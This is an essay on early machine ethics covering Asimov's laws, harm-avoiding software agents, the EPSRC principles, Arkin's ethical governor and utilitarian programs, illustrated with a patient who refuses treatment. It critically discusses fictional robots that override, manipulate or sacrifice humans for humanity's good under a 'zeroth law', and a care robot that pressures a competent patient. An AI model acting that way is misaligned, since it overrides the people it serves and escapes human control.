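# Whose Morality Was Built In? Rules, Theories and Learned Cases in Early Machine Ethics, 2000 to 2015

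## What did early machine ethics try to build, and where do people's judgements enter?

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines whose own behaviour is ethically acceptable. Researchers have also called it machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics. Between about 2000 and 2015, a small group of philosophers and computer scientists wrote programs that choose between actions on moral grounds, and argued over how such programs should work. Some gave the machine rules or a moral theory, while others had it learn from examples. The programs were few and mostly small. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* described the field as largely philosophical reflection with a few experiments.

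Computer ethics, an older field, deals with what people do with computers, and its usual topics are data privacy, security and digital rights. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) presented machine ethics as an extension of that field to what the machines themselves do. The difference matters once a machine works without anyone steering it. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson compared an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person pushes round the room, with a Roomba, which cleans the room alone. The user of a mere tool is responsible for using it properly. But they argued that the safeguards for an autonomous machine have to be built into it, because nobody can supervise its every move without losing the advantage of having one.

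Allen and colleagues thought that the need had already arisen in everyday life. Colin Allen had driven from Texas almost to the Pacific coast before he tried to buy fuel with a particular credit card. The card company's computer flagged his account because the purchase was nearly 2,000 miles from home and he had made none with the card along the way. The pump rejected the card until he explained the situation by telephone to a human agent, who removed the flag. They conceded that a tank of fuel is a small matter, but an automated medical system might deny someone an operation. They also argued that because hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, often in different companies, there may be no single person or group who fully understands how the parts will respond together to new inputs. Careful designers are then not enough, and the machine needs some ability of its own to assess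 its options.

A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reviewing a later book by Wallach and Allen, did not accept this emphasis on autonomy and pointed out that there are other ways to keep powerful machines from doing harm. A lift is in effect a robot train, but it never has to choose whom to run over because its shaft keeps people off the track. The objection is a good one for machines that engineers can fence off or that can wait for a human operator, but it is weaker for machines at a bedside or in a home, where contact with people is the purpose.

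The researchers wanted to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that acts as if it were a moral agent, whether or not it is conscious or responsible. Allen, Smit and Wallach made this "as if" a principal goal of the discipline in *Artificial Morality*. It allowed people with very different views of the mind to work together. The three disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but they agreed that people could study how to make machines behave acceptably without settling that question.

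### A short chronology

Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, before the field existed. In 1992 Peter Danielson published a book on virtuous robots for virtual games, an early effort to put morality into software. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, in which they considered a moral version of the Turing test. In this version, a judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did and tries to tell which is which. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, credited the three with coining the phrase "artificial moral agents".

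The first meeting on the subject came five years later. AAAI, the American association for artificial intelligence research, scheduled its autumn symposia for 4 to 6 November 2005, and its programme lists one on machine ethics under Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. According to *The status of machine ethics* (2007), a report on the symposium, the participants came from computer science and philosophy and compared ways to build an ethical machine. Their contributions included work on a program that learned how to apply several duties to informed consent, a mechanised logic of obligation, an artificial neural network for evaluating ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through cases.

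In 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which included *Why Machine Ethics?*. In 2009 Wallach and Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book for general readers on whether the world needs artificial moral agents and how engineers and philosophers should design them. In 2011 Cambridge University Press published the Andersons' anthology *Machine Ethics*, which grew out of the 2005 symposium and combined essays by people who had built systems with essays that raised difficulties for the whole project. Public money came late, in 2014, when the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million in grants over five years for university research on machine ethics in autonomous robots.

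### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The 2006 issue also carried *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (Moor, 2006), which gave the field much of its vocabulary. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, observed that people can hardly say whether machine ethics exists until they agree on what counts as machine ethics. He therefore separated several senses in which a machine might be ethical, two of which matter most here.

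An implicit ethical agent is a machine that its designers have made safe. Three years later, Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* gave as examples an aircraft device that warns pilots when the ground is near and a cash machine that pays out the right amount and often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. Each machine behaves according to a moral principle its designers had in mind, but contains no statement of that principle.

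An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and calculates with them. Moor compared it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, generates the legal moves and evaluates each by how far it helps towards checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would likewise represent the situation, list the actions open to it, assess each by an ethical theory and select the best. Moor distinguished this kind of machine from a full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, who also has consciousness, intentions and free will. He recommended that researchers aim for the explicit agent, since a full one might never exist and an implicit one was too modest a goal.

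People's judgements enter both kinds of machine, at different points. Someone at a bank settled the daily withdrawal limit before any customer arrived. The designer of an explicit agent supplies the principle, or a procedure for finding one, and the program works out what follows for a patient or passenger the designer never thought of. Susan Leigh Anderson had a further reason for valuing explicit agents, which is that they can cite the principle behind a choice so that the people affected can examine it.

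The boundary is less sharp than the chess comparison suggests. Moor allowed that a machine might acquire ethical knowledge by training a neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical connections until its outputs fit a set of examples. Anderson and Anderson reported the view that such a network falls in a grey area between implicit and explicit. It may judge new cases acceptably without containing any sentence that someone could read as its principle. Anyone who wants to know whose morality is in the machine would then need to look at the training examples and the people who labelled them.

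### Top-down and bottom-up

Moor's distinction concerns what is inside the finished machine. A second distinction, which Wallach traced to Allen and his co-authors, concerns how the morality gets there. In a top-down approach, the designers give the machine rules or a moral theory from which it derives what to do. Wallach cited the golden rule, utilitarianism and the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction as suitable starting points. In a bottom-up approach, the designers state no theory in advance, and the machine learns or evolves its moral behaviour from examples, feedback or selection. A hybrid approach combines the two. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Colin Allen described human moral agency as a hybrid of this kind, but judged that machines of comparable sophistication were a long way off. The terms are still used, and *Hybrid Approaches for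 Moral Value Alignment* (2023) sorts traditional work on AI safety and machine morality into top-down and bottom-up approaches.

A designer who works top-down has to pick a normative theory, a general account of what makes actions right. Four kinds appear repeatedly in the early papers.

- Utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made famous, holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net good, with everyone affected counting equally.
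- Kant's ethics rests on a test of consistency. One may act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that one could at the same time will everybody to follow.
- W. D. Ross held that people have several prima facie duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. He gave no formula for deciding which is stronger when two of them conflict.
- Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is about the character a person should have, and treats the rightness of single actions as secondary.

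These theories can recommend different actions in the same situation, so choosing among them is already a moral judgement. Allen and colleagues noticed that engineers might prefer to avoid grand theory and treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program. Somebody still has to judge whether the constraints should be specific, such as a rule to obey posted speed limits, or abstract, such as a rule never to harm a human being. They also have to decide whether each constraint is hard, so that the program may never break it, or soft, so that it may give way to other goals. The three authors called the result a "bounded morality", which works as long as the situations that arise fit the constraints its designers predicted.

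Bottom-up machines also depend on people's judgements, even though nobody writes their morality down. In Wallach's account, the designers create an environment in which the machine explores courses of action and is rewarded for morally praiseworthy behaviour, so someone must decide which behaviour deserves the reward. In simulated evolution, someone must choose the criterion of fitness that determines which programs survive into the next generation, and Wallach admitted that it was unclear what the right goal for an evolving moral agent would be. He also suggested that a system might go through a moral education modelled on psychologists' theories of how children develop, in which case the teacher's judgements would shape the machine's. Allen and colleagues were cautious about that route because the same process is not very reliable at producing moral humans.

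### Whose values, and at which step

The people who proposed these machines saw early on that somebody's morality would be in them. Allen and colleagues wrote that designers should at the very least consider "whose values, or what values, they implement", referring to values that engineers build into technology without noticing. Wallach raised much the same question about artificial moral agents and called it the obvious one for anybody who intends to build them.

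The remark contains two questions. "What values" is about content, such as privacy, welfare or keeping promises, while "whose values" is about authority, or whose judgements prevail in the machine when people disagree. Two teams might both build in respect for privacy but take their idea of a violation from different people, one from lawyers and the other from the system's users. Because people disagree about morality, an ethical machine is open to the "which ethics?" objection, that it imposes some people's morality on everyone it affects. To judge that objection, one has to know at which step in making a particular machine somebody's judgement became decisive.

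The step can easily go unnoticed, as in a demonstration video that Anderson and Anderson described of a small mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks her to show the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on how important the medication is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video indicates that the woman knows. The Andersons found this paternalistic, assuming that she was a competent adult. The designers quite possibly thought of it as a convenience feature, not as a moral position on how far one may press an adult about her health. The Andersons also quoted a warning from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering that programmers should not be left to decide ethical issues, "either implicitly or explicitly".

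A related medical case allows a comparison of quite different machines. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient refuses it. The machine must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Accepting respects the patient's right to choose, but the patient's reasons for refusing and the harm that could follow may be causes for concern.

The Andersons built their own learning systems around this dilemma. Susan Leigh Anderson recommended that researchers begin with machines that only advise the health worker, rather than ones that act by themselves. An adviser is supposed to leave the final judgement with a human, but Wallach doubted that this would last. He thought a doctor might be uncomfortable ignoring the machine's advice where patients readily sue and lawyers can read the computer's records, and he expected people to come to rely on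 such systems as if they were the decision makers. So the judgements built into an adviser matter nearly as much as those built into a machine that acts alone.

People building a machine for the medicine case make up to four choices, and somebody's moral judgement can enter at each one.

- The standard is the set of rules, the theory or the source from which the machine takes its morality. A utilitarian program would compare the total good expected from accepting and from trying again, whereas a program with Ross-style duties would set respect for the patient's choice against concern for the patient's health.
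- The description consists of the features that the machine records about a case, and the scale on which it records them. If the designers include no entry for fear, the program cannot distinguish a frightened refusal from a calm one.
- The answers are the verdicts that count as correct. A program that learns from past refusals needs someone to mark each of them "accept" or "try again", and a group of doctors might mark them differently from a group of patients.
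- The test is the way in which someone judges whether the machine has succeeded. Its makers might check its output against the opinion of specialists in medical ethics, or they might ask the patients whether they felt respected.

The list is a way to compare the early systems, not a doctrine their builders held, and it fits some systems better than others. A program that only applies fixed rules may need no labelled answers. In a program that learns from examples, the standard and the answers can be hard to separate, because the machine's standard comes mostly from the verdicts on those examples. The same few people may also make all four choices. If they do, agreement between the machine's output and their own opinion is weak evidence that anyone else would find its behaviour acceptable.

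## Whose morality is in Asimov's laws and other fixed rule sets?

The simplest way to work top-down is to write a short list of rules and make the machine follow them. The best-known list comes from fiction. When the Andersons asked in Scientific American which principles should go into autonomous machines, they acknowledged that science-fiction fans might think Isaac Asimov had already answered with his Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and published them in the story "Runaround" in 1942. In paraphrase, they are:

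1. A robot must not injure a human being or, by inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Each law gives way to those above it. A robot must refuse an order to injure someone, because human safety ranks above obedience, but it must obey an order to dismantle itself, because obedience ranks above its own survival. In the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, Asimov added a "zeroth" law above the other three, under which a robot must not harm humanity or, by inaction, let humanity come to harm. A robot may then injure one person to protect humanity. A robot formulates this law, no human in the novel adopts it, and the robots apply it because they think they can handle the problems it raises better than anyone else.

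In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke, an information technology consultant in Canberra, used the stories as a thought experiment to examine whether such rules could reliably control a real machine. Asimov wrote the laws to produce plots, and he was relieved that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. A robot that goes wrong in one of his stories is therefore poor evidence that a real one would. But the stories are a good guide to how much the laws leave for somebody else to decide.

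### Who defines the words?

Before the First Law can run on a computer, someone has to give the machine a way to recognise a human being. Clarke pointed out that a designer could define humans by skin colour, height or accent, and the robot could then injure people who did not fit the definition while still obeying the law. The robots in *Robots and Empire* recognise this danger and define a human as a member of the species Homo sapiens. Two robots in an earlier story agree to obey whichever human is fittest in mind, character and knowledge. They decide that bodily shape is irrelevant and conclude that the fittest human available is a robot.

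Real definitions have been much cruder. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov*, a roboticist experienced with rescue robots recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was actually avoiding heat sources, so its definition of "human being" was effectively "warm object". Whoever chose the sensor set that definition, probably without thinking of it as a moral decision.

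"Harm" is even harder to define. A designer might restrict it to bodily injury, but a mind-reading robot in one of Asimov's early stories also counts hurt feelings, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. The designer also has to decide how a high chance of slight harm to one person compares with a low chance of serious harm to another. As Clarke observed, most of the probabilities in such calculations are somebody's estimates. Asimov's later robots simplify the comparison by considering only the number of people harmed, because judging each person's talent or usefulness would take too long, but this is also a contested moral position.

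The word "inaction" in Asimov's First Law determines how far a robot must go to help. In "Little Lost Robot", robots disrupt work by rescuing workers from doses of gamma radiation that are harmless over short periods. Officials who need the work done obtain robots whose First Law has no inaction clause, and so decide how much protection the workers get. The shortened law leaves a loophole, because a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then choose not to.

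Under the Second Law, a robot must tell an order from a casual remark and decide whose orders to obey. One of Asimov's characters asks whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot or a criminal. As written, the laws give no person priority over another, so a stranger could cancel the owner's instructions. Clarke thought this egalitarian, and contrasted it with ordinary information technology, which organisations design mainly for their own benefit. A hospital is unlikely to buy a machine that any visitor could redirect. In practice, the buyer or manufacturer would add a list of people entitled to give orders, and the robot would no longer treat everyone's orders equally.

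Someone also has to set the ranking of the laws. In "Runaround", two astronauts on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a place where a gas could destroy the robot. The order is weak and the robot's drive to protect itself is unusually strong, so it circles the selenium at the distance where the two are equal. The astronauts end the circling by putting themselves in danger, which brings in the First Law. Under a strict ranking, the robot would not have circled, because any order would override self-protection. The laws in the story act more like weights, and Clarke noted that their force varies with each machine's programming.

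### A patient who refuses treatment

The medicine case shows how much depends on these definitions. Suppose first that the designer defines harm as damage to the body. The patient's refusal is an order under the Second Law, but leaving the illness untreated would allow harm through inaction, which the First Law forbids. Because the First Law takes priority, the robot must keep trying to change the patient's mind, even after the patient has understood the risks and decided. On a strict reading, it might even have to go beyond persuasion.

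If the designer also counts distress or loss of control over one's own body as harm, then both overriding the patient's refusal and accepting it cause harm. Both harms fall under the First Law, so the ranking of the laws doesn't determine which matters more, and someone has to decide how much distress outweighs how much illness. The laws seemed to give a clear answer in the first version only because the designer had left these harms out of the definition. If the disease were infectious, a robot might also decide under the zeroth law that humanity's interest came before anything the patient wanted.

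Tom Sorell, a philosopher, discussed a similar conflict in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* (2017). Falls are an everyday hazard for people over 65, but an older person may reasonably prefer that risk to constant monitoring. A care robot that let its user take a steep walk would break the First Law. Sorell concluded that robots and families should respect a competent adult's decision and neither prevent it nor report it to others. He limited this to decisions that lead only to minor injury, so his argument does not settle the case of a patient who may die without treatment. Asimov's fiction offers little help with such a case beyond suggesting that people should keep robots out of the operating theatre.

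Clarke saw a tendency towards paternalism in the laws, and thought the zeroth law made it worse. That law lets robots act for the good of humanity, and a telepathic robot in the later novels feels entitled to manipulate people's minds for their own benefit. To make the stories consistent, Clarke had to write out several more laws that Asimov had only implied, including one that forbids robots to help build other robots that are not subject to the laws. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot's behaviour. The stories alone cannot prove so general a claim. It is easier to accept his narrower point that if the values of one period are scattered through a machine's programming, people in a later period may find them very difficult to replace.

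### A version of "do no harm" for software

A few researchers tried to turn the First Law into working code. In *The First Law of Robotics*, the University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) began with a software agent whose user orders it to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. Weld and Etzioni gave the agent two kinds of instruction about which facts it should leave alone, rather than attempting a general theory of harm.

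The first instruction is called dont-disturb. Let W0 be the state of the world when the user gives the command, and let W1 to Wn be the states after each action in the agent's plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of condition C that is true in W0 is also true in every later state. A user might require that each file either still exist or have a copy on tape. The second instruction, restore, is weaker. The agent may break the condition while it works, but must make it true again by the final state Wn, unless the user's goal makes that impossible. An agent might unpack a compressed file to search it and then compress it again.

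The agent tests each action before adding it to a plan. If deleting a paper would break the tape condition, it has four possible responses:

- It can show that there is no real conflict, because the file did not exist in the first place.
- It can prevent the harmful effect, if that effect only occurs in certain circumstances.
- It can make the action harmless by other means, such as copying the file to tape.
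- It can give up the action and look for another plan.

In this example the file exists and deletion always removes it, so only the last two responses are available. The test takes little computation, which mattered to Weld and Etzioni because an agent that had to prove every action harmless in a rich logic might never finish. They also set a ranking in which dont-disturb conditions override the user's orders, and the user's orders override restore conditions.

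Weld and Etzioni's scheme is more modest than Asimov's law because it counts as harm only what the person writing the conditions has listed. That also makes it easier to hold someone responsible for the definition. Weld and Etzioni recognised that users might have different notions of harm, and they saw a weakness in agents with built-in reactions, which engineers would have to rebuild for each user. With written conditions, a new user can in principle supply a new list. But the scheme does not settle who writes the list when several people have a stake in the result.

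The choice of starting point is also a moral one. The agent must not make things worse than they were in W0, but it has no duty to repair what was already wrong. If a file that should be private is already open to everyone, the agent may leave it open. In the medicine case, the illness is part of W0, so a condition protecting the patient's health would stop the machine from making the patient sicker but would not oblige it to press for treatment. This leaves out most of Asimov's clause against allowing harm through inaction.

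Weld and Etzioni considered restoring the duty to prevent harm. They called an agent vigilant if it stops a human from harming herself, and their primitive example was the message asking whether you really want to delete all your files. Their conditions could specify whose actions the agent should police, from one user to everyone. They were doubtful about the idea because the agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve and might tidy up in the middle of their work. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers and do nothing useful. They guessed that people would find it extremely annoying, but did not test this. The rest of the scheme assumes that the agent knows everything relevant, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has a predictable effect, which is fairly close to true when managing files on a disk but not when caring for a patient.

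### Rules for the robot or rules for its makers?

These difficulties all concern how well the laws protect people, but Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, asked whether the laws were fair to the robot. She took her case from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which Andrew, a household robot with a talent for carving wood, wins the right to his earnings and then his legal freedom. The laws remain in his programming, so when a group of bullies order him to undress and take himself apart, he has to obey. He cannot defend himself because he might hurt them, and he is saved only when a member of his former owner's family arrives.

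Anderson read the story as Asimov's rejection of his own laws. She compared Andrew's position to slavery and argued that a being like him meets most or all of philosophers' proposed requirements for moral rights, which makes it wrong to impose the laws on him. If she is right, the laws contain the morality of the masters. The argument applies only to a machine like Andrew, which nobody was close to building, so she added that the laws would be an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the machine's status. She preferred a set of duties that people could amend in light of ethical experts' judgements.

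Other critics thought that the mistake was to address rules to the robot at all. In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, who worked on automation at Ohio State University, argued that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety when the law treats it as a product. After an accident, people look for whoever built the machine, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to supervise it. Murphy and Woods proposed three laws of responsible robotics in place of Asimov's:

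1. People must not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the first two laws.

To put the new first law into practice, Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like those on aircraft, and they complained that some university teams preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. The law also changes whose morality counts, because regulators and professional bodies set the standards that the robot's designers have to meet. The second law drops the equality that Clarke had found in Asimov. A robot might ignore a hacker completely, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the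 request. In a hospital this could protect patients, if their role includes the right to refuse treatment. But it could equally favour the consultant, since the hospital would probably decide what each role includes.

### Principles from a committee

A group in Britain reached a similar conclusion a year later. In September 2010 two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, gathered about 25 people at a hotel in the New Forest. Alan Winfield (2010), a roboticist who took part, described the group as a core of robotics and AI researchers joined by academics from psychology, law, ethics, philosophy, culture, performance and art history. He had always insisted that Asimov's laws were worthless as a moral code, but he helped draft five new "laws" that applied to people rather than robots.

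Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprinted the result, which the engineering council had put online in 2011. The five rules can be paraphrased like this:

- Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots, as far as is practicable, to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
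- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots are manufactured objects. Designers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

These rules contradict Susan Anderson's argument, because a tool has no rights to violate. They also deal better with the patient who refuses. In their commentary on the second rule, Boden and colleagues imagined a care robot that records a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. They wrote that designers have to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and control over their own life, such as refusing treatment, but did not say where the balance lies. Legislators and courts would decide much of it, since the rule refers designers to existing law and rights.

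We know who wrote these principles, which is unusual among rule sets of the period. Fourteen people signed them. Eleven worked at British universities, one at the Italian Institute of Technology and one at a robotics company, and the last, Vivienne Parry, chaired the workshop. None listed an affiliation with a hospital, patients' organisation or trade union. Lilian Edwards (2010), a technology lawyer in the group, published a preliminary legal wording on her blog and invited comments. An earlier draft allowed owners to build self-defence into a robot, but the group deleted that permission, although they believed that doing so went further than existing law.

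The second rule's reliance on existing law drew criticism. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, warned that existing law and ethics might need development, and that some settings call for attention to more local regulations. In a University of Oxford account of a later workshop on the principles, the writer argued that ethics must involve dialogue and close listening among everyone affected. The 2010 meeting included a wide range of academic disciplines, but this did not guarantee a wide range of affected people. However, its members called their rules a living document and said they wanted to provoke a more open discussion.

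No machine could run the five rules, and their authors did not intend one to. Clarke had expected that any real laws of robotics would have to come out of a political process, which would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" and not a specification that someone could program. The British Standards Institution nevertheless incorporated the rules into its guide to the ethical design of robots.

### Fixed rules on the battlefield

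The British group's exception for national security excludes the machines for which fixed rules matter most. Asimov's laws do not help much with these machines either. As Sorell remarked, a military drone that kills attackers to save its own side's citizens both obeys and breaks the First Law. The person controlling it cannot break the law, since it applies only to robots.

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, took his rules from the law of war instead. Colin Allen writes in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that Arkin's book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, was the first to give a design specification for robots that can use lethal force. The design's central component is an "ethical governor". Just before the robot acts, the governor checks the action that the rest of the system has proposed against a set of constraints, and blocks it if it would break one of them.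 If a later review shows that the robot has broken a rule, a second component, the "ethical adaptor", updates the constraints to make this less likely to happen again.

The adaptor does not revise the rules themselves. Allen contrasted this with the hybrid approach that he and Wallach favoured, in which a machine might reform its principles after seeing their results. Arkin treated rules such as the Geneva Conventions as known and fixed, so the robot could not interpret or revise them. The morality in the machine is therefore fairly clearly that of the states that negotiated the treaties, which set the general limits, and of the commanders who issue the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may fire in a particular operation. Engineers translate both into constraints. Arkin could point to agreements that governments had signed, whereas only Asimov and his editor had agreed on Asimov's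 laws. Civilians in the robot's path would have had a say in the rules only through their governments, if at all.

Arkin argued that such a robot could behave more ethically than a human soldier. People in battle become angry or frightened and commit war crimes, and he believed that robots would not have these reactions, although he accepted that they would need some guidance that works as emotion does. This is a plausible argument that robots would obey the rules better, but it does not show that the rules are good. Allen noted that a soldier on the front line might like the idea of sending a robot into a cave with permission to kill anything that moves. If a commander's instructions allowed that, a robot would carry them out more reliably than a frightened soldier would.

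The main objection concerns the facts the governor needs before it can apply any rule. Arkin considered only robots that engage identifiable hostile forces on a well-defined battlefield, but in many wars the enemy is hard to identify. Murphy and Woods had pointed out that robots could not infallibly recognise human beings, let alone perceive their intentions. A treaty may forbid attacks on civilians, but someone still has to define what a civilian looks like through the machine's sensors and how certain an identification must be before the machine fires. A farmer carrying a rifle could count as a civilian under one engineer's threshold and as a target under another's, even if both machines follow the same treaty.

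## Who decides what a utilitarian machine adds up?

A utilitarian machine looks easier to build than one that follows Asimov's laws or the law of war. It has a single principle, so nobody has to rank its rules. Jeremy Bentham described applying that principle as "moral arithmetic". In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) said they had started with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it was the one theory that clearly tried to make ethics computable. "Hedonistic" means pleasure is the only good and displeasure the only bad. "Act" means the machine evaluates each action separately, without checking whether it follows a useful general rule.

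### How Jeremy calculates

In the program Jeremy, the user describes an action, names a person it affects and estimates how the action would feel to that person, on a five-step scale from very pleasurable to very displeasurable. The user also rates that feeling as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely, then repeats these steps for every affected person and every action under consideration. Jeremy converts the feelings into 2, 1, 0, -1 or -2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and presents the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, they are equally right under utilitarianism.

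The Andersons also published a version of the formula that takes account of how long each feeling lasts:

Total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

Intensity again runs from -2 to 2, and duration might be measured in days. Suppose a health worker uses this version for the patient who refuses treatment, and the patient's daughter wants the treatment to go ahead. All the numbers in the table are invented.

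| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | Patient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Accept the refusal | Daughter | -1 | 5 | 0.6 | -3 |
| Try again | Patient | -1 | 2 | 1 | -2 |
| Try again | Daughter | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |

Accepting the refusal scores -1 and trying again scores 0, so the machine recommends trying again. If the health worker leaves the daughter out, accepting scores 2 and trying again scores -2, so the machine recommends accepting. It also recommends accepting if the health worker includes the daughter but rates the patient's displeasure at being pressed as -2 instead of -1, because trying again then scores -2, below the -1 for accepting.

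Jeremy's simpler formula gives a different answer again. If the patient's feelings are very likely and the daughter's are somewhat likely, accepting the refusal scores 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3 and trying again scores -0.8 + 0.5 = -0.3, so Jeremy would recommend accepting. The patient and the daughter feel much as they did before, but the daughter's feelings no longer get extra weight for lasting longer.

These invented totals are close, and such small changes would make no difference in a lopsided case. But health workers are more likely to want advice about close cases, where whoever lists the affected people and sets the scale decides what happens. The builders set the scale, and by stopping it at -2 they made the worst terror count only twice as much as mild annoyance of the same length. The user lists the people and supplies the estimates. In a hospital, the user would probably be the health worker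 whose recommendation the patient has just rejected, and who may well think a second conversation would be only a slight nuisance. Later researchers tried Bentham-style scoring on text from the web, which means some of these estimates no longer come from the user.

### Would a machine follow the theory better than people do?

Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of such a program might have advantages over people, who tend to estimate, favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some possible actions. The program could do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. They concluded that machines could follow the theory at least as well as people, given the same data.

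The condition about data limits all three advantages. Exact multiplication does not improve a rough guess about how upset a daughter will be. Jeremy also compares only the actions that the user enters, so a health worker who types in "accept" and "try again" will not learn that it might be better to wait a day or ask a colleague to explain the treatment. The Andersons imagined an adviser that would prompt its user for alternatives, which would help, but the user would still have to think of them. The program is impartial in treating every number alike, but it cannot detect whether the user has entered a low number for someone he dislikes.

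Even with perfect data, impartiality would still be a moral position that many people reject. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, defended it with an example of two driverless cars. One carries five people and is about to be hit, and the other carries one person and blocks the first car's escape. If both cars are impartial, the second drives off the road and sacrifices its passenger. If the manufacturer has programmed the second car to protect its own passenger, perhaps because buyers prefer that, the five are likely to be hurt. The example makes a reasonable case for having all cars follow the same rule. But the lone passenger may think a car owes something to the person inside it, just as many patients think a doctor owes more to them than to their relatives.

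Philosophers have objected to strict impartiality even as a standard for people. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. A utilitarian might find an impartial justification for saving the wife, but Williams thought a husband who needed one would have "one thought too many". Susan Wolf argued that a person completely dominated by morality would have no room for the interests and attachments that make a life worth having. If they are right, the partiality the Andersons hoped a machine would remove is not always a fault.

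### Grau and the robot that sacrifices people

Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, asked whether these objections apply to machines. He had published a shorter version in the 2006 special issue on machine ethics. He took his examples from the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a central computer reinterprets Asimov's First Law along the lines of the zeroth law and decides it must restrain people, and sacrifice some of them, to save the species from itself. Grau noticed that the film gives no reason to think the computer has miscalculated, so if its actions are wrong, the fault must lie in the theory.

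An earlier scene shows that impartial calculations can give different answers. A robot can save either a detective, who has a 45 per cent chance of survival, or a little girl, who has an 11 per cent chance. It saves the detective, who never forgives it. Grau suggested that a utilitarian might dispute the robot's arithmetic, because the girl has more years ahead of her, is probably capable of more joy and may have more people to mourn her. Saving her would be the better choice only if her survival were worth more than about four times his (45 divided by 11). A designer could claim to be impartial by counting either each life equally, which would save the detective, or each unit of future happiness equally, which might save the girl.

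Grau thought that the detective was really objecting to the calculation itself, much as Williams had. He considered that objection powerful against human utilitarianism because the agent has to set aside his own attachments. It need not apply to a robot, because its creators can avoid giving it any. Grau also suggested that it might be wrong to build a robot with personal projects and then make it suppress them for the general good.

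Grau did not think engineers could escape a second objection, which concerns the people a machine's decisions affect. John Rawls had argued that utilitarianism takes a kind of choice that makes sense for one person and extends it to a whole society. I may accept a painful operation now for the sake of my health next year, because I both suffer the pain and enjoy the benefit. When a machine makes one person suffer so that another can benefit, the person who suffers gets nothing in return. Grau's example was a utilitarian doctor who kills a lonely, healthy person and uses the organs to save five others. A robot doctor would violate the victim's rights in the same way a human doctor would.

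The medicine case contains a mild version of this. With the invented numbers in the table, pressing the patient lowers the patient's score by four points, from 2 to -2, and raises the daughter's by five, from -3 to 2. The machine therefore recommends pressing a competent adult in order to comfort someone else. Grau concluded that robots should not act as utilitarians towards people, and that a utilitarian machine would be unsuitable even as an adviser when the user's actions affect others, which rules out the use for which Jeremy was designed.

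A utilitarian could answer that the daughter's distress is as real as the patient's, and that ignoring it also makes somebody suffer. This is a fair reply when the stakes are small and everyone has to give way sometimes, but it is much less convincing in the case of organs. Grau thought utilitarianism might still suit how robots treat one another if they could feel but had no individual identity, because the boundaries between individuals would then matter less.

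### Can a machine compare two people's pleasure?

Utilitarians who accept every such trade still need a common unit. Jeremy adds the patient's "somewhat displeasurable" to the daughter's "somewhat pleasurable" as though both described feelings of equal strength. But two people can both use the scale correctly even if one calls a bad night dreadful and the other barely complains about a broken arm.

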